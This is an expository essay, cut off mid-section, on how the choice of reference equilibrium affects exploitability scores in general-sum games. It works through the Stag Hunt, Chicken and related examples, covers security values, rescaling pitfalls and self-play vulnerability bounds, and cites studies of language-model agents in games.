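# Choosing the reference equilibrium when exploitability is measured against equilibrium payoffs

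## What does it mean to measure exploitability against an equilibrium payoff?

Exploitability is a measure from game theory of how badly an agent can do against an opponent who knows its strategy and plays to take advantage of it. Researchers use it mostly to evaluate programs that play poker and similar games. A win rate depends on which opponents the agent faced. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that tests against fixed opponents can reward a brittle agent that has learned those opponents' quirks but would do badly against anyone who studied it. Exploitability instead takes the agent's payoff against the most damaging opponent and compares it with a standard, usually the agent's payoff at an equilibrium of the game. In the games the measure was first devised for, that standard is a single number. Many other games have several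 equilibria with different payoffs, so the score depends on which one the evaluator picks.

### Games, best responses and equilibria

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A pure strategy is one definite move. A mixed strategy is a random choice among moves with fixed probabilities, and its payoff is the average over the possible outcomes. Payoffs are specified by role, such as row player or first mover, because one role can be more favorable than the other.

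A best response is a strategy that earns its player as much as possible given what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by switching alone. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize, but games often have more than one. The definition also doesn't require an equilibrium to be good for any of the players.

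### The zero-sum case

Exploitability in its traditional form applies only to two-player zero-sum games, as Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, notes. In such a game one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value, *v*: player 1 has a strategy that earns at least *v* on average against anything, and player 2 has a strategy that holds player 1 to *v* at most. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines the exploitability of a strategy as the difference between the value of the game and the strategy's worst-case payoff. If *u*(*x*, *y*) is what player 1 earns by playing *x* against *y*, then

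exploitability of *x* = *v* − (the lowest *u*(*x*, *y*) over all *y*).

Rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, has a value of 0. A player who always throws rock loses every round to paper, so their exploitability is 1. A player who throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, also does worst against paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so their exploitability is 1/4. A player who throws all three equally often has an exploitability of 0.

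Other papers write the same quantity differently. *Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) subtracts the strategy's payoff against a best-responding opponent from the player's equilibrium payoff. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (Fujii, 2023) subtracts the opponent's equilibrium payoff from the opponent's best-response payoff. In a zero-sum game the results are equal, because any increase in the opponent's payoff reduces the player's by the same amount.

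None of these papers has to specify an equilibrium, because all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same payoff. Suppose (*x*, *y*) and (*x′*, *y′*) are both equilibria. Player 1 cannot gain by switching from *x* to *x′* while player 2 plays *y*, so *u*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *u*(*x′*, *y*). Player 2 wants *u* to be low and cannot gain by switching from *y′* to *y* while player 1 plays *x′*, so *u*(*x′*, *y*) ≥ *u*(*x′*, *y′*). Therefore (*x*, *y*) pays player 1 at least as much as (*x′*, *y′*). Swapping the two equilibria in this argument gives the reverse inequality, so the payoffs are equal. The strategies are also interchangeable, meaning that *x* from one equilibrium and *y′* from the other form an equilibrium too.

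An equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game also guarantees its payoff. Abe and Kaneko (2021), in *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, state the condition for an equilibrium (*x\**, *y\**) as

*u*(*x\**, *y*) ≥ *u*(*x\**, *y\**) ≥ *u*(*x*, *y\**) for every *x* and *y*.

The left half means that an opponent who departs from equilibrium can only help player 1, or leave things as they were.

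The evaluator often does not need to know the game's value, which is intractable to compute in large games such as poker. *Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization* avoids computing it by averaging what a best responder earns against each strategy in a pair, one for each player. The value is *v* for one player and −*v* for the other, so it cancels in the average.

### Equilibria that pay different amounts

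In general-sum games, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss, none of this holds automatically. Evaluators now test agents in such games. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 language models through 38 games, including several whose players do better by coordinating. A standard example, and one of the games in that set, is the Stag Hunt. Two hunters choose, without conferring, whether to go after a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. In the version here, the agent's payoff comes first in each cell:

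| | Opponent hunts stag | Opponent hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches alone gets 3 instead of 4. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches alone gets 0 instead of 2.

There is also a mixed equilibrium. Suppose the opponent hunts stag with probability *q*. Hunting stag then earns 4*q* on average, and hunting hare earns 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*. A player has reason to randomize only if the two moves earn the same, which happens when *q* = 2/3. The game is symmetric, so in this equilibrium both hunters hunt stag with probability 2/3, and each earns 4 × 2/3 = 8/3, or about 2.67. There are no other equilibria, because the only best response is stag when *q* is above 2/3 and hare when it is below, and the best response to either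 definite move is the same move.

A player in the same role of the same game can thus earn 4, 8/3 or 2, depending on the equilibrium. Rules that select an equilibrium by total welfare, risk, the worst case or players' expectations of one another do not all select the same one.

The Prisoner's Dilemma, played once, raises no such difficulty. With the payoffs Affonso used for each round, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. A lone defector earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and its payoff of 1 is the only equilibrium payoff available as a standard. One may dislike that standard, since both players would prefer 3.

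### Equilibrium strategies that do not secure their payoff

A single equilibrium does not restore everything that holds in zero-sum games. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, work through a game that the economist John Harsanyi discussed in 1964:

| | Column plays x | Column plays y |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays x** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Row plays y** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

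At the only equilibrium, Row plays x 4/5 of the time and Column plays x half the time. Row earns 1.5 and Column earns 1.6. If Column always plays y instead, Row's equilibrium strategy earns 4/5 × 0 + 1/5 × 2 = 0.4, about a quarter of its equilibrium payoff. Column still earns 1.6, because both of its moves earn the same against that strategy.

The trouble arises because Row's probabilities in a mixed equilibrium are the ones that make Column indifferent between x and y, so they depend only on Column's payoffs. In a zero-sum game, Column's payoffs are Row's with the sign reversed, so making Column indifferent also protects Row, but that doesn't hold in this game. Row can guarantee the equilibrium payoff by playing x with probability 1/4, which earns exactly 1.5 against either column, but this strategy is not part of any equilibrium of the game.

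The game theorist Robert Aumann gave a similar example, which Tennenholtz (2011) reproduces in *Competitive Safety Analysis*. Row's payoffs are 2 and 4 in the top row and 6 and 0 in the bottom row; Column's are 6 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 4 in the bottom row. Row's equilibrium strategy is to play each row with probability 1/2. This earns 3 at equilibrium but only 2 if Column always plays the right-hand column, whereas playing the top row with probability 3/4 guarantees the equilibrium payoff of 3. More generally, Tennenholtz proved that in two-by-two games without dominated moves or certain payoff ties, whenever a player's safest strategy is mixed, it guarantees what that player earns at an equilibrium.

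According to Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, Harsanyi argued in 1966 that a player in such a game should use the strategy with the best guarantee, while Aumann and Michael Maschler, writing in 1972, did not know what to recommend but leaned the same way. Hargreaves Heap and Seven report that by 1985 Aumann found it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". For measurement, this means only that an evaluator cannot assume that an agent playing its part in an equilibrium will score zero. The equilibrium payoff can still be a sensible standard even where the equilibrium strategy is a poor way of reaching it.

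The problem is worse when a game has several equilibria, because each player can follow an equilibrium strategy without their combined strategies forming an equilibrium. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) uses the example of Chicken, in which two drivers head for a single-lane bridge. If both swerve, they each earn 0. If only one swerves, that driver earns −1 and the other earns 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each earn −10. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. If both play their part in the equilibrium they prefer, they crash, although either could have guaranteed at least −1 by swerving.

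### The general formula and the two test opponents

Carrying the measure into general-sum games therefore takes a decision. The evaluator names a **reference equilibrium**, the equilibrium whose payoff to the agent's role serves as the standard of comparison. What the agent's role earns there is the **reference payoff**, *R*. Then

**equilibrium-relative exploitability = *R* − (what the agent earns against the test opponent).**

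A positive score means that the agent earned less than the reference, and a negative score means that it earned more. The definition has the same form as the zero-sum one, with *R* in place of *v*. Unlike *v*, which is determined by the game, *R* can be a choice. Scores can also be negative, which is impossible in a zero-sum game because no strategy has a worst-case payoff above *v*.

A measure of exploitability must also specify the **test opponent**, the opponent used to probe the agent. A *best-responding* test opponent knows the agent's strategy and maximizes its own payoff. A *hostile* test opponent minimizes the agent's payoff, even if this lowers its own. The two are the same in a zero-sum game, so the older definitions could use "best response" and "worst case" interchangeably. Hostile opponents have also long been considered outside zero-sum games. In a passage from their 1944 book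 that Ismail quotes, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what a player can secure even against an opponent "guided by the desire to inflict a loss".

In Chicken, an agent that always drives straight earns very different payoffs against the two test opponents. A best responder swerves, so the agent earns 1. A hostile opponent also drives straight, so both earn −10, which is a good reason to doubt that many opponents would do it. Still, Ganzfried argues for taking such play seriously because even an opponent without malice may have a different model of the payoffs or may have computed a different equilibrium. He proposes assuming that the opponent is hostile with a set probability and is otherwise a best responder. Under this assumption, a driver in Chicken should play the mixed equilibrium strategy of swerving nine times in ten if that probability is at most 0.1, and should always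 swerve if it is higher.

A hostile opponent minimizes the agent's payoff, so it never gives a lower exploitability score than a best-responding opponent. The two scores are equal in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where both opponents defect against every agent. That game also has only one equilibrium, so there is only one possible reference payoff.

Best responses can tie, however, and the agent's payoff may then depend on which one the opponent plays. In Harsanyi's game, Column's two moves are equally good for Column against Row's equilibrium strategy, but one gives Row 2.6 and the other 0.4. With *R* = 1.5, Row's score is either −1.1 or 1.1, depending on how the evaluator breaks the tie. Breaking ties against the agent is the cautious convention, and it makes the best-responding score here equal to the hostile one. Row's protective strategy scores 0 under any convention.

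The formula counts the agent's own payoff, while Fujii's version counts the opponent's gain. The two give the same answer only in zero-sum games. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a best responder to an agent that always cooperates will defect and earn 5, which is 4 more than at equilibrium. The agent earns 0, which is 1 less than at equilibrium. Its exploitability is therefore 4 under Fujii's version but 1 under the formula used here, which measures the agent's loss.

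"Exploitability" can also refer to a different quantity. For games with any number of players, Ganzfried defines the exploitability of a combination of strategies as the largest gain that any one player could make by switching alone. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* averages those gains over the players. If one hunter in the Stag Hunt goes after the stag and the other after the hare, the stag hunter could gain 2 by switching and the hare hunter could gain 1, so the largest gain is 2 and the average is 1.5. Neither version needs a reference equilibrium, but both are zero at all three equilibria of the Stag Hunt, including the one that pays 4 and the one that pays 2. They measure how far a combination of strategies is from being stable, not how much a single agent loses relative to what it might have earned.

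Published comparisons of guarantees with equilibrium payoffs can depend on which equilibrium is the reference, even when nobody disputes the mathematics. Tennenholtz considers two users who each send a message over a fast line or a slow one, where sharing a line halves its worth to each. Suppose the fast line is worth 30 and the slow one 24. A user can guarantee 20 by choosing the fast line with probability 4/9, and each user also earns 20 at the mixed equilibrium. Tennenholtz correctly states that the guarantee equals the payoff at that equilibrium. The game has two other equilibria, in which the users take different lines, one earning 30 and the other 24. Exploitability here is the equilibrium payoff minus what the safe strategy earns against a hostile opponent. It is 0 if the reference is the mixed equilibrium, and 4 or 10 if the reference is one of the others, depending on which line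 the user takes there.

### A floor under every version of the score

Comparing against a player's **security value** does not require choosing an equilibrium. The security value, also called the maximin value, is the highest payoff the player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the Stag Hunt it is 2. Hunting hare earns at least 2 whatever the opponent does, and any chance of hunting stag lowers the guarantee because the opponent may hunt hare.

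In every equilibrium, a player's payoff is at least its security value. Hargreaves Heap and Seven give the proof. The player's equilibrium strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies, so it earns at least as much as the player's maximin strategy would earn against them. The maximin strategy earns at least the security value against any opponents, so the equilibrium strategy does too.

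Write *s* for the security value and *a* for what the agent earns against the test opponent. Since *R* ≥ *s* for every possible reference equilibrium,

*R* − *a* ≥ *s* − *a*.

The shortfall from the security value is therefore a lower bound on every version of the score, for either test opponent. An agent that earns less than its security value has a positive score whichever equilibrium is the reference. In a zero-sum game, the security value is the value of the game, so the bound matches the original definition of exploitability.

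In other games, the bound can be loose even when there is only one equilibrium. In a three-by-three game that Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct, the only equilibrium pays each player 5.75, but the most a player can guarantee itself is 5.5, so every agent scores at least 0.25 against a hostile opponent. A small positive score therefore doesn't mean that an agent is badly designed.

The security value can also change for reasons that have little to do with how the agent plays. Ismail starts from a game equivalent to one of Aumann and Maschler's, whose only equilibrium gives the row player 3, which is also that player's security value. He then gives both players an extra move, called "trick". A player who uses it gets 0, and an opponent who doesn't also use it gets slightly less than 0. The old equilibrium remains and still gives the row player 3, because the column player would go from 4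 to 0 by switching to trick. But the row player's security value falls from 3 to 0, since every other move now risks a small loss. Both players using trick is a new equilibrium, which gives each of them 0. An agent that gets 2 in both games would be 1 below the security value in the original game and 2 above it in the new one.

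## What changes when the reference changes, and what stays the same?

For a single game and a single role, changing the reference equilibrium adds the same amount to every agent's score. The ranking of the agents and the gaps between their scores stay the same, but a score can change sign or cross a fixed pass threshold. The ranking can change if the evaluator divides scores by the reference payoff, cuts off negative scores, or gives each agent its own reference.

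### Two agents in the Stag Hunt

Suppose one agent always hunts stag and another always hunts hare. The best-responding test opponent makes the same move as the agent, so always-stag earns 4 and always-hare earns 2. The hostile test opponent hunts hare against both, which leaves always-stag with 0 and always-hare with 2. Subtracting these payoffs from the three equilibrium payoffs of the Stag Hunt gives the scores:

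| Agent | Test opponent | Agent earns | Score if *R* = 4 | Score if *R* = 8/3 | Score if *R* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stag | Best-responding | 4 | 0 | −1.33 | −2 |
| Always hare | Best-responding | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Always stag | Hostile | 0 | 4 | 2.67 | 2 |
| Always hare | Hostile | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |

Always-hare has an exploitability of 2 if the reference is the stag equilibrium and 0 if it is the hare equilibrium, although it plays the same way and earns the same amount in both cases. Under all three references, always-stag's exploitability is 2 lower than always-hare's against a best responder and 2 higher against a hostile opponent. The ranking of the two strategies here therefore depends on the test opponent and not on the reference.

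### The constant shift

This holds in any game. Write *a*(*x*) for what agent *x* earns against the test opponent. Its score is *R* − *a*(*x*) under one reference and *R′* − *a*(*x*) under another, so

new score = old score + (*R′* − *R*).

The added amount is the same for every agent, so the difference between the scores of two agents *x* and *y* is *a*(*y*) − *a*(*x*), which does not depend on *R*. An evaluator who only wants to know which of several agents is hardest to exploit can therefore use any equilibrium as the reference. This also holds for scores summed over many games, provided every agent plays the same games in the same roles.

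The sign of a score is less dependable. An evaluator might take a positive score to mean that an agent was exploited, or might set a maximum allowed score. If the maximum is 1 and the test opponent is a best responder, always-hare fails with *R* = 4 but passes with *R* = 8/3 or *R* = 2.

The ratio between two strategies' exploitability also changes. Against a hostile opponent, always-stag is twice as exploitable as always-hare if *R* = 4 and four times as exploitable if *R* = 8/3. If *R* = 2, always-hare scores 0 and the ratio is undefined. So a claim that a training method halved exploitability is hard to interpret without knowing the reference.

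Changing the reference equilibrium can change comparisons between roles, because a different equilibrium may be better for one role and worse for the other. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) uses the example of two people who each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, Row gets 3 and Column gets 2. If both choose Stravinsky, Row gets 2 and Column gets 3. If they choose differently, both get 0. Suppose an agent always chooses Bach in either role. A best responder also chooses Bach, so the agent earns 3 as Row and 2 as Column. With the Bach equilibrium as the reference, its exploitability is 0 in both roles. With the Stravinsky equilibrium, it is −1 as Row and 1 as Column, so the agent looks exploitable only as Column. The average over the two roles is 0 with either reference, so it doesn't show this change.

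The constant shift also depends on the test opponent staying the same when the reference changes. Best-responding and hostile opponents meet this condition, but not every measure uses them. Wellman and colleagues describe NE-regret, the most a player could gain by switching strategy while everyone else plays a given Nash equilibrium. This equals the player's equilibrium payoff minus what its strategy earns against those opponents, so it has the form *R* − *a*(*x*), but choosing another equilibrium changes both terms. In the Stag Hunt, always-stag has an NE-regret of 0 and always-hare has 1 at the stag equilibrium, but at the hare equilibrium always-stag has 2 and always-hare has 0, so the ranking reverses within a single game.

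Nash averaging uses the equilibrium with the highest entropy, roughly the most random one, as the reference for NE-regret. In the Stag Hunt, that is the mixed equilibrium, where both moves earn 8/3. Both agents then have the same NE-regret, 0.

### How rescaling can flip a ranking

Evaluators who combine losses from several games often want to keep the games with the largest payoffs from dominating the total. They can do this by dividing each loss by *R*, which expresses it as a fraction of the reference payoff. Suppose an evaluator does this for the Stag Hunt and a second game whose only equilibrium pays 3. Agent A earns 0 in the Stag Hunt and 3 in the second game, while agent B earns 2 and 1.

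| | Total if *R* = 4 in the Stag Hunt | Total if *R* = 2 in the Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 4/4 + 0/3 = 1.00 | 2/2 + 0/3 = 1.00 |
| **Agent B** | 2/4 + 2/3 = 1.17 | 0/2 + 2/3 = 0.67 |

Agent A looks less exploitable if the reference is the stag equilibrium, and agent B does if it is the hare equilibrium. Without the division, they would tie under either reference, because each earns 3 in total. Dividing by *R* weights Stag Hunt payoffs by 1/*R*, so switching from the stag equilibrium (*R* = 4) to the hare equilibrium (*R* = 2) doubles their weight. That helps B, which earned 2 in the Stag Hunt, but not A, which earned 0. The ranking changes at *R* = 3, so the mixed equilibrium, where *R* is 8/3, also favors B.

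In a single game, dividing losses by *R* preserves the order of the agents if *R* is positive and reverses it if *R* is negative. In Chicken, an agent that always swerves earns −1 against a hostile opponent, and one that always drives straight earns −10. If the reference is the equilibrium in which the agent swerves, *R* is −1 and the losses are 0 and 9. Dividing by −1 gives 0 and −9, so the agent that always drives straight appears less exploitable.

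Computer scientists face a related problem when they compare the speed of machines. *How not to lie with statistics* warns that the arithmetic mean of normalized benchmark results leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommends the geometric mean. Here, that would mean multiplying the fractions *a*/*R* that an agent earned in each game and taking the appropriate root. A new reference in one game would then multiply every agent's result by the same factor, so the ranking would stay the same. But payoffs in games, unlike running times, are often zero or negative. Agent A's geometric mean would be 0 because of its result in the Stag Hunt, however well it did elsewhere, and negative payoffs can leave the mean undefined.

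When the agents are language models, the evaluator should also rescale the scores afterwards, not the payoffs in the prompt. Multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant makes no difference in game theory, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that all five models in its main analysis changed how often they cooperated as the payoffs varied over five orders of magnitude. Grok mostly defected at the smallest stakes and mostly cooperated at standard ones. If an evaluator divided the payoffs in the prompt by *R*, a new reference could change what the agents do, and then the constant shift would no longer hold.

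Setting negative scores to zero causes a different problem. Against a best responder with *R* = 2, always-stag scores −2 and always-hare scores 0. Setting the −2 to zero gives them the same score, although always-stag earned twice as much. It can also reverse a ranking over several games. Suppose agent C earns 4 in the Stag Hunt and 1 in the second game, and agent D earns 2 in each. C has the lower total loss with either reference, by 2 to 3 with *R* = 4 and by 0 to 1 with *R* = 2. But if the evaluator sets C's Stag Hunt score of −2 to zero, C's total with *R* = 2 rises to 2 and D moves ahead.

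One could instead divide by *R* minus the security value, so that an agent scores 0 if it earns the reference payoff and 1 if it earns only what it could have guaranteed itself. The score is undefined when *R* equals the security value. This happens in the Stag Hunt if the reference is the hare equilibrium, where both are 2, and in every two-player zero-sum game.

Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents division by zero, but the score then depends on the constant chosen. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of social behavior in language-model agents, adds such a constant when it rescales its own scores between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a calibration set, and then limits the results to the range from 0 to 1. If an evaluator added 0.01 to the denominator in the Stag Hunt with *R* = 2, always-stag would score 200 against a hostile opponent, and with 0.001 it would score 2,000.

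### When each agent has its own reference

Some researchers compare an agent with its own results in training. This is a sensible way to measure how much an agent loses when it meets strangers, but *R* then differs between agents and no longer cancels when they are compared. Suppose one agent learned to hunt stag in training and another learned to hunt hare, so their references are 4 and 2. Both then meet a partner that hunts stag 80% of the time. The stag hunter earns 3.2 and the hare hunter earns 2.8. Measured against their own references, the stag hunter scores 0.8 and the hare hunter −0.8, so the agent that earned more looks worse. Under any shared reference, the stag hunter's score would be better by 0.4.

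Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) used a measure of this kind in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained several pairs of agents in the same way, using a different random seed for each pair. They then subtracted the average reward of agents paired across runs (cross-play) from that of agents trained together (self-play), and divided the difference by the self-play reward. On one map of a laser tag game, independently learning agents earned 30.44 in self-play and 20.03 in cross-play, a loss of 34.2%. On another map the loss was 71.7%. In a game of gathering apples, where the agents had little need to coordinate, it was 0.3%.

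The self-play reward is not necessarily an equilibrium payoff, but it affects the score like any other agent-specific reference. Lanctot and colleagues also tested a method that trains agents against mixtures of policies. On the first laser tag map, its agents earned 28.20 in self-play and 26.63 in cross-play, a reported loss of 5.5%, compared with 34.2% for the independent learners. Part of this improvement comes from the lower reference. Measured against the independent learners' self-play reward of 30.44, the loss would be 12.5%, still far below 34.2%.

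In a third game, where two agents had to reach their destinations, ranking the agents by percentage loss in cross-play gives a different result from ranking them by payoff. The independent learners earned 2.2% less with strangers than with their training partners, while the agents trained against mixtures earned slightly more. Yet the independent learners' payoff with strangers was still higher, at 106.32 compared with 91.49. The paper does not claim an improvement in this game.

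### Vulnerability in self-play

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, give an agent-specific measure that they call vulnerability. Let *s* be the combination of strategies that all players learned in training, *sᵢ* the strategy of player *i*, and *S′* a set of strategies that the other players might use instead. Then

vulnerability of *s* for player *i* = *uᵢ*(*s*) − (the lowest *uᵢ*(*sᵢ*, *s′*) over all *s′* in *S′*).

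The payoff *uᵢ*(*s*) replaces *R*. If *S′* includes every strategy available to the others, the test opponents are hostile. If it includes only strategies that self-play could produce, the measure gives the worst result in cross-play. In one game, two players earn 1 each for choosing the same letter and 0 otherwise. One run of self-play may settle on *a* and another on *b*. Agents from the two runs earn 0 together, so each has a vulnerability of 1.

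MacQueen and Wright study self-play with no-regret algorithms, which learn to do at least as well on average as any single fixed move would have done. The learners' joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one move. Their moves may be correlated because the learners have reacted to the same history. A new opponent does not share that history, so MacQueen and Wright keep only each player's overall probability of making each move. The resulting strategies do not always form an equilibrium, and when they don't, *uᵢ*(*s*) is not an equilibrium payoff.

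Their main theorem limits vulnerability in games that are close to a set of separate two-player contests. It compares the real game, which has *n* players, with a simpler one in which each player uses the same strategy in a two-player constant-sum game against each of the others and adds up the results. (In a constant-sum game, the two payoffs always add up to the same number.) The bound uses two quantities:

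- δ is the most by which any player's payoff in the real game can differ from its payoff in the simpler game.
- γ is the most that any player could gain in one of the two-player games by switching strategy, when the players are at an equilibrium of the simpler game as a whole or within 2*n*δ of one.

The theorem bounds the vulnerability of a strategy learned in this way at (*n* − 1)γ + 2δ, even against hostile opponents. In a two-player constant-sum game, the agent loses whatever an opponent gains by switching. An opponent who can gain at most γ by switching can therefore reduce the agent's payoff by at most γ, and with at most *n* − 1 opponents the total loss is at most (*n* − 1)γ. The 2δ covers the difference between the real game and the simpler one, once for the training payoff and once for the test payoff.

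The three-player game Offense-Defense shows why γ matters. Player 0 can relax or defend, and players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack each other. Attacking player 0 while it relaxes takes β from it, and attacking someone who is attacking player 0 also takes β. At one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes while the others attack each other, and everyone earns 0. Neither attacker gains by switching to player 0 on its own, because it would win β from player 0 and lose β to the other attacker. But if both switch, player 0 loses 2β. The game splits exactly into two-player contests, so δ is 0, and γ is β. The bound is therefore 2β, which equals player 0's vulnerability.

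The theorem gives no useful bound for the Stag Hunt. The nearest constant-sum game has δ = 1.25 and γ = 1.5, which gives a bound of 4. But an agent's payoffs in the Stag Hunt range from 0 to 4, so it could never lose more than 4. Always-stag does have a vulnerability of 4 if its training reached the stag equilibrium.

The bound is much more useful in three-player Leduc poker, a small poker game on which MacQueen and Wright ran 900 self-play trainings in 30 groups. They estimated δ and γ only for the strategies that training produced, and a second theorem gives the same bound for matches among those strategies. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which implies a bound of about 0.026 in a game where each player starts by putting in 1 chip. The bounds were on average 2.51 times the actual vulnerability. In a toy version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, one player must signal to two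 others which of two hands has come up, and different runs learned opposite meanings for the signals. Vulnerability and the bound were both about 1, which is the whole difference between success and failure in that game.

Low vulnerability is not evidence that an agent earns much. An agent that learns in training to always hunt hare has a vulnerability of 0, because it earned 2 in training and can never earn less.

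The structure behind the theorem also limits how much the choice of a shared reference can matter. In the master's thesis *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen (2023) proves that when δ is 0, all of a player's equilibrium payoffs lie within (*n* − 1)γ of a single number. The player's payoffs in two reference equilibria can therefore differ by at most 2(*n* − 1)γ. If γ is also 0, the player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, as in a two-player zero-sum game.

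A game can give its players the same incentives as a zero-sum game and still have equilibria with different payoffs. MacQueen takes matching pennies, in which one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't, and adds a move that lets either player opt out, giving both 0. Every equilibrium gives both players 0. Suppose Row also gets a bonus *c* whenever Column opts out. Row cannot influence the bonus, so its best responses and the equilibria stay the same. But Row now gets *c* at the equilibrium where both opt out and 0 at the one where both toss their coins, so an evaluator could use either number as *R*.

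## What happens when the reference is the equilibrium with the highest welfare?

A **welfare function** combines the players' payoffs into one number, for example by adding them up. The welfare-maximizing equilibrium is the one that scores highest on the evaluator's chosen function. The function only selects the equilibrium, and *R* is still the agent's own payoff at that equilibrium.

In the Stag Hunt, the selection is easy because both hunters earn the most at the stag equilibrium. Game theorists call an equilibrium **payoff-dominant** if every player prefers it to every other equilibrium, and any welfare function that rises when everyone's payoff rises will select it. With *R* = 4, always-hare scores 2 against a best responder, the highest score it could get with any of the game's equilibria as the reference.

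### Counting missed cooperation

The main argument for this reference is that two agents can be stuck at an equilibrium that is bad for both. If that equilibrium is the reference, they score 0 and the results don't show the loss. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar argument about the goals of learning algorithms. Baumann considers the common goal of convergence to a Nash equilibrium a poor one because many equilibria have low welfare. Baumann would rather have learners reach a Pareto-optimal equilibrium where there is one, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Baumann also finds a stricter goal plausible, which is to reach the equilibrium with the highest welfare.

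Language models do miss gains of this kind. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), one model played three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative chose one of four plans, and all three voted on it. A single no vote gave every group its fallback payoff. Two of the plans would have benefited every group, but the groups agreed on such a plan in only 6 of 60 games. In the other 54, the proposer chose a plan under which one group would have lost points, and that group's representative voted it down. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the groups agreed on a plan that benefited all of them in 31 of 60 games.

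Under a unanimity rule, it is an equilibrium for all three representatives to reject every proposal, because none of them can pass a plan by switching alone. The groups in the 54 failed games lost nothing relative to that equilibrium, but all three groups in each game lost relative to an equilibrium in which the representatives pass a plan that helps everyone.

### Exploited by whom?

One objection to this reference is that an agent can look exploited when nobody gained from its loss. Two hunters who both go after hares each have an exploitability of 2, but neither took anything from the other. In ordinary usage, an agent is exploited only if someone else benefits. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes rational agents exploiting an unconditional cooperator by reducing its welfare to increase their own. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents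 across languages* also treats exploitation as one-directional. In its symmetric games, two agents that make the same move earn the same amount, so neither exploits the other, even if both defect.

One can reply that the score measures the payoff an agent gave up, not what an opponent took from it. An agent that always hunts hare gives a best responder no reason to hunt stag. If the agent hunted stag, the best responder would too, and the agent would earn 4. I think this is a good defense of the score, but it abandons the usual meaning of "exploitability". With this reference, a positive score means only that the agent earned less than its role earns at the highest-welfare equilibrium, so "shortfall" would be a more accurate name.

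A little arithmetic separates the two meanings. Compare the players' payoffs in the test with their payoffs at the reference equilibrium. In any two-player game,

agent's loss = opponent's gain + fall in the total payoff.

With always-hare, the agent and its opponent each lose 2, so the total payoff falls from 8 to 4. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional cooperator loses 1 relative to mutual defection while its opponent gains 4, so the total rises by 3. Both agents have positive exploitability scores, but only the cooperator's opponent profited. In a zero-sum game, the total never changes, so any loss to the agent is a gain to the opponent and the word "exploitability" isn't misleading.

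The reply also depends on the test opponent. The security value in the Stag Hunt is 2, so with *R* = 4 every agent has an exploitability of at least 2 against a hostile opponent. It makes little sense to say that always-hare gave up 2 here, because no strategy would have earned those 2 points against that opponent. Baumann similarly points out that no learning algorithm can reach a cooperative outcome with an opponent that always defects.

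The score also doesn't reflect how risky it would have been to try for the better equilibrium. Affonso also tested a riskier Stag Hunt. Two hunters get 5 each if both hunt stag and 3 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 4 and the stag hunter gets 0. Hunting stag is now worthwhile only if the other hunter does so with probability above 3/4, compared with 2/3 in the standard version. Always-hare still scores 5 − 3 = 2. Affonso labels the hare equilibrium in the standard game risk-dominant, and an evaluator who cares about this risk might prefer it as the reference.

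### Welfare functions that disagree

So far, "highest welfare" has been unambiguous because one equilibrium was better for everyone. In many games, no equilibrium is. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, brought this problem into AI research with an asymmetric version of the concert game from the previous section:

| | Column plays B | Column plays S |
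|---|---|---|
| **Row plays B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both playing B (BB) is an equilibrium, and so is both playing S (SS). In the mixed equilibrium, Row plays B with probability 2/3 and Column plays B with probability 1/3, and both players get less than in either of the other two equilibria. If the players can both see a coin toss, they can use it to choose between BB and SS. This is a correlated equilibrium, because when one player follows the coin, the other gets 0 by playing a different move.

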